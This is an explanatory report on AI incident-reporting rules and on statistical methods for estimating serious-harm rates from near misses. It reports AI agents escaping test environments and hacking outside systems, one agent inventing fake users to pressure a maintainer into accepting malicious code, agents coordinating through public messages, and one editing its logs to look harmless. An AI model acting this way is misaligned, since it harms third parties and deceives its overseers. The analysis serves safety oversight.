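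They recommend that reporting at first be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for the rest. A broad or unclear duty to report could discourage people from taking part or flood the system with poor data. This is a sensible way to start, but their proposal covers harm after deployment. The breaches of 2026 that caused the most alarm happened during training runs and tests, and a system built only for deployed products would have missed them.

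### What the laws require

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | The same | 2 to 15 days for a first report |
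| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" of four kinds | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | The three agencies | None, because reporting is voluntary |

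Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. Under the Code, the first report is due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Wei and Heim favour this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents, because a short first notice lets the government respond while the company is still investigating.

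SB 53 defines its four kinds of incident narrowly. Two require a death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

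GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The breach injured nobody, and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion, so it could have qualified in California only as deception.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, as will Illinois under a similar law that takes effect on the same date. But a shorter deadline won't get an event reported if the definition leaves it out. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. If a developer had 50 control incidents and near misses in a year and none injured anyone, it could correctly report zero to California, and an estimator who took that zero as evidence of safety would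 be badly wrong.

Even in the EU, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission considered the companies' disclosures insufficient and asked both for more information in October, but it had not found a violation of the Act.

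### The American federal process since October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. On October 9, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called disclosure a national security obligation for all AI companies. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

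A week later, according to Hoefer, the force held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA came out the next day. It includes a channel for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies, so it covers far more than any of the laws do, but following it is voluntary.

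On November 12 Michael told the AI task force about progress on national reporting standards for AI developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). No account of the meeting describes a finished standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make incident reporting a federal requirement and override state law in three areas, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

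Accounts of the same meeting differ on who would get legal protection. Shorouk News (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (2026) describes relief for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA, too, mentions protection only for providers of critical infrastructure. If Geller is right, Hugging Face might benefit but OpenAI would not, and developers would have no new reason to report incidents involving their own models.

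### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published its brief in September 2026. It asks lawmakers in the US states and the EU to do seven things:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses. California would then learn of some breaches before one injures someone.
2. Include incidents in training, testing and internal use. This would settle the EU's dispute over tests.
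3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose which days its outside investigators examined after the Hugging Face breach.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by testing safe harbours, which are limited legal protections for companies that report.
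7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The fourth matters more than it may appear to, because until someone links an attack to AI, the victim can report an attack but not an AI incident. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, and the registry had to stop accepting new users. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a group of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained "oai". OpenAI was still investigating.

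The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, is a good precedent for independent investigation. Wei and Heim think companies have been more willing to cooperate with it because it has no regulatory power. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

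The first recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because companies can still disagree about what counts as a near miss. Lawmakers could start with events that are easier to verify, such as any case in which an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident and the Claude break-ins, but not the false police tip.

### Legal exposure, security and volume

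Hoefer warns that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to write less down, which leaves investigators with less to find.

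Developers currently face little legal risk under the main US computer crime law because it requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. But Dickinson Wright describes a Senate bill, announced on October 1, that could expose companies building or running AI agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Such a law would give developers more reason to prevent breaches, but also to hide them.

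The usual reply is to offer a safe harbour, which IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would give AI companies the kind of immunity that pilots get. He also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, whereas the public did not know about the 2026 breaches until the companies chose to disclose them.

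A developer's incentive to report a breach depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it. In an invented example, a developer would pay a $10 million penalty if outsiders discovered a breach, and reporting it would remove the penalty but cost $1 million in bad publicity. If outsiders would discover half of such breaches, reporting saves an expected $5 million in penalties, five times its cost. If they would discover only 2%, it saves $200,000, a fifth of its cost. Reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is above 10%. A safe harbour therefore works best together with a penalty for hiding incidents and some independent way to find them, such as outside auditors with access to the logs.

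The second objection is that a report could teach attackers how to repeat the breach. Wei and Heim agree that sharing security flaws carries risks, but developers need to hear about unsafe behaviour in each other's models. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public. Exceptions would be narrow and time-limited, and the company involved would not decide on them alone. Several major developers already have an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how it is used are unclear.

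Volume is the easiest of the three to manage. ASRS receives an average of more than 40,000 reports a year, so an agency can probably handle a large number if it has enough analysts. A regulator can also ask for monthly totals of minor events and full reports only on serious ones. A developer whose filter blocks 900 malware requests a month would then send that count and the total number of requests, instead of 900 separate reports.

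### How long the notices took

Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip of July 18, and roughly another week to tell the Philadelphia police, in early October. Police criticised the delay. The State Department waited even longer to hear about the visa applications. If PJ Media's dates are right, the first applications were almost 14 months old by then.

Legal deadlines would have done little to shorten the time before the police were told. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and even a 72-hour deadline from discovery would have brought the notice forward by only a few days. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident, so faster monitoring would have helped much more.

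In the Medicare case, the delay came after discovery, because OpenAI wanted to complete its internal investigation first. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A phased report would have suited this case, since the company has to include only what it knows that day in the first notice.

An estimator needs the dates when each event happened, when someone noticed it, and when the affected party or regulator heard about it. With these dates, the estimator can see how incomplete the counts for the latest months are likely to be. An analyst who counted July's incidents at the end of August would have missed the false tip and might have concluded that July was safer than it was.

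### What public databases can supply

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors filter them before publication. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search the web for media reports and classify them. Both are free to use and cover many countries and kinds of harm, so they are good places to look for scenarios missing from a risk model or events that don't fit a taxonomy.

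Incident databases are much less useful for estimating a rate. Wei and Heim found that they lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups, which can't see a developer's logs. Press reports rarely give the number of test runs, so the estimator usually has a count of events but no number of runs to divide it by.

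Databases built on press reports also omit near misses that never become public. The false tip could not have appeared in either database before October, nearly three months after it happened. An editor who read about the attack on RubyGems in May would have had no reason to treat it as an AI incident.

A chart of such records by publication date can mislead in the other direction. According to Flores, Anthropic began searching its own logs for breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Other disclosures followed over the next few months, some after outside researchers had found the incident. The chart would therefore show a sharp rise in the second half of 2026 even if agents had behaved the same way since the spring. Charting events by the date they happened removes part of this error, but more searching will still turn up more events.

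One event can also enter the records twice, because the developer and the victim describe different things. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, while OpenAI's account covers 41 servers and four private code repositories. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to July 9, during the test, and OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11 to 13. Someone who knew only these dates and numbers might count two attacks.

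Accounts from both the victim and the developer are useful because the victim's logs show what the agents did to its systems, while only the developer's records show what task the agents were working on and which safeguards had failed. The agency that receives the first report can link the two accounts by giving the event a number and asking everyone else involved to use it.

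## Estimating a rate from near misses and small harms

Most records of frontier AI events contain no serious harm, so an estimator can't find its rate by counting. The alternative is to count the events that came close and estimate how many of them would go further:

serious-harm rate = near-miss rate × escalation probability

The near-miss rate is the number of near misses per unit of exposure, such as a test run, and the escalation probability is the chance that a near miss escalates to serious harm. If 2% of runs produce a near miss and 1 in 50 near misses escalates, 1 run in 2,500 ends in serious harm.

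The count has to include events that reached the same point and then caused harm. If 90 events stopped in time and 10 caused harm, the escalation probability is 10 out of 100. Multiplying only the 90 by 10% would give nine harms instead of ten. If some kinds of near miss are much more likely to escalate than others, the estimator calculates a rate for each kind and adds the rates.

### Ten near misses in 122 runs

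The formula can be applied to figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. It then invented other users to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in any of the runs.

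| Quantity | Observed | Best estimate | 95% range or upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses per run | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Harms per run | 0 of 122 | None from the count alone | 2.4% |
| Harms per near-miss run | 0 of 10 | None from the count alone | 26% |

Each upper limit is the highest true rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no harm. If each run had a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in 122 runs would be (1 − p)^122, which falls to 5% when p is 2.4%. With only 10 runs, the chance falls to 5% when p is 26%.

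Multiplying the near-miss rate of 8.2% by the escalation limit of 26% gives about 2.1%, only slightly lower than the 2.4% obtained by ignoring the near misses. Even that small improvement depends on treating 8.2% as exact. Using the top of its range, 14.4%, gives 3.7%. The near misses add nothing here because both calculations rely on the same observation, that nobody was harmed.

Near misses become useful when the escalation probability comes from other data. As an invented example, suppose AISI arranged a trial in which maintainers received 200 malicious code changes like the agent's and accepted 6. The escalation probability would be 3%, with a 95% range of 1.4% to 6.4%. If all ten near misses had been of this kind, the chance of malicious code getting into a real project would be 8.2% × 3%, or about 0.25% per run. Even with both terms at the top of their ranges, it would be 0.9%, well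 under the 2.4% limit.

The trial would have to resemble the real event. Maintainers who know about the test will probably read more carefully, and a trial that submits only a code change would leave out the pressure that the agent's fake users put on the maintainer. The 3% would not apply to other kinds of near miss, such as the agent's attempts to send harmful files directly to people.

### Why 8.2% is not a deployment rate

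The figure is an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, a rate of 21% across its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in 44. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the figure would probably have been more than twice as high.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one sustained line of activity. The range of 4.5% to 14.4% assumes independent runs, so it is too narrow. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the range would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

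AISI also ran the tests with open internet access and no filters against cyber misuse, conditions that ordinary users don't have. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the result as a failure rate for commercial AI, and AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

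Estimating a deployment rate from these tests requires at least two more numbers. Suppose 1 customer session in 10,000 involves a comparable hacking task, and the filters fail in 5% of those. The rate of unsanctioned action would then be 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.082, or about one in 2.4 million sessions. Both added numbers are invented, and an error in either changes the estimate by the same factor. The calculation also assumes that customers' agents have the same freedom on the internet as AISI's did.

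The count of zero harms depends on how harm is defined. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in a software developer's blog post (Willison, 2026), a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. If any unauthorised access counts as harm, the ten near-miss runs include one small-scale harm, and the upper limit on the rate of escalation to harm of any kind rises from 26% to 39%.

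Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in other tests that month, models sometimes compromised outside systems. A count based only on AISI's runs would be zero and would miss these cases.

### How nuclear regulators estimate escalation

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how likely near misses were to escalate. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme on the recommendation of the Lewis group, which had criticised the *Reactor Safety Study*. A precursor is an event that could have been a step towards damage to a reactor's core.

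Analysts start from the event reports that plant operators have to file. They screen out those that clearly pose little risk and put the rest through a computer model of the plant, built from event trees and fault trees. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures:

- If something actually started to go wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already happened.
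- If equipment was broken or degraded but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while the fault lasted.

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, though the threshold is higher for initiating events at some plants. It calls a precursor important if the result is at least 1 in 10,000, and significant if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

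On August 10, 2020, a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its connections to outside power. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment. Debris then clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety equipment after about 25 hours, and the core was never damaged.

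The method is set out in NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021):

1. The analysts set the probability of a weather-related loss of outside power to 1, because it had happened, and the probability of every other kind of starting event to zero.
2. They entered the observed failures as certain. These included the clogged strainer and the failure to get outside power back within 12 hours.
3. For the equipment that had worked, they generally kept its ordinary probability of failure. Both generators had run throughout, but the model still gave them a chance of failing.
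4. They added up the probabilities of all the sequences that would have ended in core damage. In the largest, which contributed about 35%, both generators and both high-pressure cooling systems failed and nobody restored power within half an hour.

The conditional probability of core damage was 1 in 1,250, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. That made the storm an important precursor, although the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that emergency systems stayed functional and inspectors found no violations.

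AI developers would be most tempted to skip the third step. The generators worked that day, but another pair in the same storm might have failed. An analyst who assumed they were certain to work would have removed the largest sequence and concluded that the plant had been in little danger.

The result also depended heavily on the plant's portable backup pumps and generators, which nobody had used. If the analysts had left them out, the probability would have been 78 in 10,000, almost ten times as high. There was little data on how reliable such equipment is, so the analysts assumed that it fails three times as often as permanent equipment. When they made it ten times as likely to fail, the result rose by 57%. When they made the operators five times as likely to misuse it, the result rose by 135%. Better data on the operators would therefore have narrowed the estimate more than better data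 on the equipment.

For NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights*, staff then ran a similar storm through the models of eight other plants with different designs. AI evaluators could do the same with the July incident by asking how far the same agent would have got in another laboratory's test environment.

For the agent's malicious code, the method would treat the missing filters as a certain failure. It would use the 3% from the invented trial as the chance that the maintainer accepts the code, even though the real maintainer refused. If there were also a 20% chance that someone installs accepted code before anybody spots the problem, the conditional probability of that outcome would be 3% × 20%, or 0.6%. The weak point is the model used to estimate these probabilities. The NRC has a model for each plant, built on decades of equipment records, but no AI developer has published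 anything comparable for its safeguards.

Counting near misses isn't enough to estimate risk, because a few of them can account for most of it. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) states that the NRC received 165 event reports in 2024 and screened out 141 at the first stage. The NRC identified ten precursors that year, including one that had no event report. Of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried as much risk as about 67 of the others.

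### Updating a rate when new events arrive

A developer will usually have an older estimate when new events come in. Bayesian updating combines the two, with weights that depend on how much evidence lies behind each. For events that occur independently at a steady rate, a common version treats the older estimate as if it were data, a events in b agent-days. After x new events in t agent-days, the updated rate is:

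(a + x) / (b + t)

Suppose the developer starts from 1 control incident in 1,000 agent-days and then sees 4 in the next 1,000. The updated rate is 5 in 2,000, or 2.5 per 1,000 agent-days. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 5.1 per 1,000.

If the developer replaced the model between the two periods, the old data may be a poor guide to the new model. An analyst can discount the older evidence, for instance by giving it one-fifth of its weight, so that it counts as 0.2 events in 200 agent-days. The updated rate is then 4.2 events in 1,200 agent-days, or 3.5 per 1,000. The plausible range widens to about 1.0 to 7.6 per 1,000 because the estimate rests on less evidence.

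The one-fifth weight is a judgment about how similar the two models are, and the mathematics can't supply it. Whoever makes the estimate should therefore show how the result changes with the weight. In this example, full weight gives 2.5 per 1,000 and no weight gives 4. If the developer's limit is 6 per 1,000, the best estimate is below it whatever the weight. If the limit is 3, whether the estimate falls below it depends on the weight, and the developer should collect more data before relying on the result.

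A jump from one event to four does not show that the new model is more dangerous, because a single event in 1,000 agent-days is weak evidence about the old rate, which could easily have been 2 or 3 per 1,000. Given that uncertainty, the chance of four or more events in the second period is 1 in 16 even if nothing has changed. This calculation assumes that the four events were separate, not four results of the same fault.

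The same approach works for the escalation probability, but with ten near misses the result depends largely on the starting assumption. If an estimator starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after ten near misses without harm is 8.3%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0% and 100%, leads to 4.5%. Both estimates are valid, although the first is nearly twice the second.

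### Forecasting outputs too rare to appear in a test

Some events are too rare to show up in a test but likely to occur when millions of people use the model. If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average. A test with 1,000 of those queries would almost certainly find none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model can answer the same query in different ways. It can refuse 9,999 times and give dangerous instructions once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

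The developer first estimates the elicitation probability of every query in a test set, including those that have produced only refusals. It then takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities, looks at how the probability rises from the tenth to the first, and extends that trend to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

The trend is a straight line only after the elicitation probability p is converted to the score −log(−log p), which rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4, so the exponent's size has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 (a chance of about 1 in 460) and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (about 1 in 60).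 A developer that had tested 1,000 queries and never seen a harmful answer would learn that, among 100,000 queries, at least one will probably produce a harmful answer fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, they underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries, instead of the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because a developer may release a model based on an estimate that is too low.

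The average error across those test sizes was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. An estimator could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two limits that differ by a factor of three.

For most of the tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement that mixing bleach and vinegar makes chlorine gas. This takes little computation, but a model can give the same information in many other words. They also made forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and assumed that queries after release come from the same source as those in the test. That assumption fails when attackers change their approach after a refusal.

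Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the first of these limits in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate the probability that a model gives any answer that an automated judge would classify as harmful. Sampling the model until such answers appear would take too long, so they alter its internal activity to produce an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and those answers have an average weight of 1 in 5,000, the original model's rate is 1 in 10,000.

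This technique, known as importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The brute-force runs also show how much a single answer per query can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once. After 10,000 answers per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

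Wording made an even larger difference. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. When another language model rephrased the question without trying to trick Phi-4, the chance was 19%. A forecast based on one wording of each question could therefore be badly wrong about real users, who will phrase the same question in many ways. Angell and colleagues found that they could still predict the worst case among unseen wordings if their test set included a sample of rephrased questions.

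Their technique needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models without the developer's help. It also depends on the judge, which may miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one.

Both methods help with the first term of the formula, since they estimate how often a model produces something dangerous. They don't estimate the escalation probability, which still has to come from elsewhere. Neither team tested agents that work for hours. The agent behind the malicious code pursued its plan for more than a day, and each action depended on how GitHub and the maintainers had responded to the previous one. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with a simulated user, but simulating the internet would be much harder.

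### The accident pyramid

Many safety managers have relied on a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. The ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he claimed that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. The numbers form a pyramid when drawn as layers.

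If Heinrich's ratio held for AI, an estimator could put the probability of escalation at 1 in 330, or 0.3%, and apply it to any count of near misses. But AISI's ten near-miss runs are compatible with any probability up to 26%, more than 80 times as high, so they don't support using his figure.

The ratio varies even in the workplaces it was meant for. Frank Bird, another insurance specialist, analysed more than 1.7 million accident reports in 1969 and arrived at 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. That is twice as many near misses per serious injury as Heinrich reported, perhaps partly because Bird defined and counted them differently. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived.

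A weaker claim, that places with more minor accidents also have more fatal ones, would still be useful, but the evidence for it is mixed. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen (1998) compared fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991 and found that the two moved in opposite directions. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that less severe injuries at a site helped predict deaths there.

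Both results can be right. Minor events should predict fatal ones when the two share causes, as when a loose rock bruises one miner and kills another, but should predict little when the causes differ. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But managers could not tell from a drop in slips and falls whether a tower was about to overfill with flammable liquid. Reporting may also explain some of the Finnish result, since a workplace that hides its minor accidents will look safe until someone dies.

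In an invented AI example, a developer has 1,000 near misses a year in which agents submit forms they shouldn't, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. It also has five in which an agent gets out of its test environment, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of serious harms is 0.01 from the forms and 0.1 from the escapes. Halving the form submissions would cut the total number of near misses by almost half, but it would cut the expected number of serious harms by less than 5%. Preventing a single escape would cut the expected number of serious harms by 18%.

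### When more reports don't mean more danger

The number of reported events depends on how often events happen and how often someone notices and reports them. Suppose a developer's agents cause 40 near misses a year. In the first year staff report a quarter of them, so the log contains 10. The developer then trains its staff, and the next year they report half, so the log contains 20. The log would also contain 20 if staff had kept reporting a quarter and near misses had doubled to 80.

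The two explanations call for opposite responses, since one year's staff deserve praise and the other year's agents need investigation. To separate them, the developer has to measure the reporting rate independently. It could do so in several ways:

- Audit a random sample of runs in full. If reviewers find 8 near misses in the sample and staff had reported only 2 of those, the reporting rate is about 25%.
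- Plant imitation events in the logs. If a monitor catches 30 out of 50, it probably catches about 60% of real ones of the same kind. Twelve real detections would then imply about 20 events, or between 17 and 26 once the uncertainty in the 60% is included.
- Follow a kind of event that is hard to miss, such as an outage of an internal service. If those stay level while reports of subtler events double, better reporting is the more likely explanation.
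- Correct recent months for delay. If past reports show that 60% of events come to light within a month, the estimator divides a one-month-old count by 0.6.

Planted events are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. A monitor that catches every crude fake may still miss an agent that edits its earlier activity to look harmless, as the agent in AISI's tests did after someone challenged its code. The estimate of 20 would then be too low, and the trial would not reveal the error.

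Incomplete reporting also distorts the escalation probability, because people report harm more reliably than they report close calls. Suppose 1,000 events occur and 10 of them cause harm, so the true escalation probability is 1%. If staff report all 10 harmful events but only a tenth of the other 990, the log contains 109 events and the apparent escalation probability is about 9%.

If both terms of the formula come from this log, the errors cancel and the estimator still gets 10 harms. They don't cancel if the terms come from different sources. Multiplying the 1,000 events found in a full audit by the log's 9% gives about 92 harms instead of 10. Multiplying the log's 109 events by an accurate 1% from safeguard tests gives about one. An estimator who replaces one term with better evidence therefore has to check whether the other term still matches it.

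AISI's data on its 122 runs are more complete than most in this respect. Its security team first noticed unusual traffic from a single system, but staff then reviewed every run using automated scans and expert reading. AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so its figures for earlier months may still rise.

### Reading a near miss as reassurance

Even an accurate record of near misses can lead people to the wrong conclusion. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this by asking people, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft because of time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the same flaw destroyed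 the mission.

The manager had made the same decisions in every version, and luck kept the near miss from becoming a failure. Participants still rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a possible storm that could damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. The near misses seem to have made that chance feel less dangerous.

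The near misses are somewhat reassuring, because a safeguard that has held ten times is probably better than an untested one. But they are also evidence that the danger arises more often than expected. Suppose AISI had expected unsanctioned actions in 1% of runs and had no idea how likely they were to escalate, so it used 50%. It would then have estimated a 0.5% chance of harm per run before the tests. After ten near misses without harm, the escalation probability might fall to 8.3%, as in the earlier calculation, but the near-miss rate is now 8.2%. The estimated chance of harm therefore rises to about 0.7% per run.

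The wording of a report can change how people respond. In later experiments on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became less willing to protect themselves, for example by buying insurance, when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more willing when they saw it as one that almost happened. A report on the July tests could truthfully say that every attempt failed. It could also say, as AISI does, that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

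A developer can reduce the effect of wording by including an estimated escalation probability and its range in the report, as the NRC did for Duane Arnold. A manager who reads only that the core was undamaged may move on to the next item. If the report also says there was a 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage, the manager can compare the storm with the other precursors and see that it was among the most serious in a decade.

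## Filling the gaps with expert judgement and test results

Some parameters have no past events from which to estimate them. For example, no biological attack in the past 50 years has killed 100,000 people. Murray and colleagues point out that such a record at least puts an upper bound on the rate, but the bound is loose. The 95% upper limit is a yearly chance of 5.8%, so the record is consistent with 3%, 0.3% or 0.003%. The record also includes almost no years in which attackers could have used a capable AI system.

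Analysts can fill this kind of gap with test results or with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. Most estimates need both, because a test measures what a model can do, and experts still have to judge how much that would help an attacker.

### How to ask experts for a number

Most studies of AI risk use some version of the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions more than once and sees the group's answers and reasons in between. A sound procedure has five steps:

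1. Write questions that people can read in only one way. "How likely is a serious AI-assisted attack?" leaves the harm, the year and the role of AI open. "What is the chance that a deliberately released pathogen kills more than 100,000 people in 2028?" does not.
2. Collect estimates separately. Each specialist gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The last number matters because a range of 10% to 30% held with 60% confidence would be roughly 0% to 40% at 90% confidence.
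3. Exchange reasons. The aim is to share evidence and find misunderstandings, and the panel doesn't have to agree.
4. Let each specialist revise in private. The organisers should keep the first answers too, so that they can see if everyone simply moved towards the most confident speaker.
5. Score the panel on questions with known answers. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions should capture the truth about 18 times. If only 11 ranges do, the person's other ranges are probably too narrow as well.

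SaferAI also gives its specialists practice questions and has experienced forecasters probe their reasoning. This takes a lot of work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time effort from each specialist for one risk model.

### What biologists and forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Their main task was to estimate how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about what AI could do.

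| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
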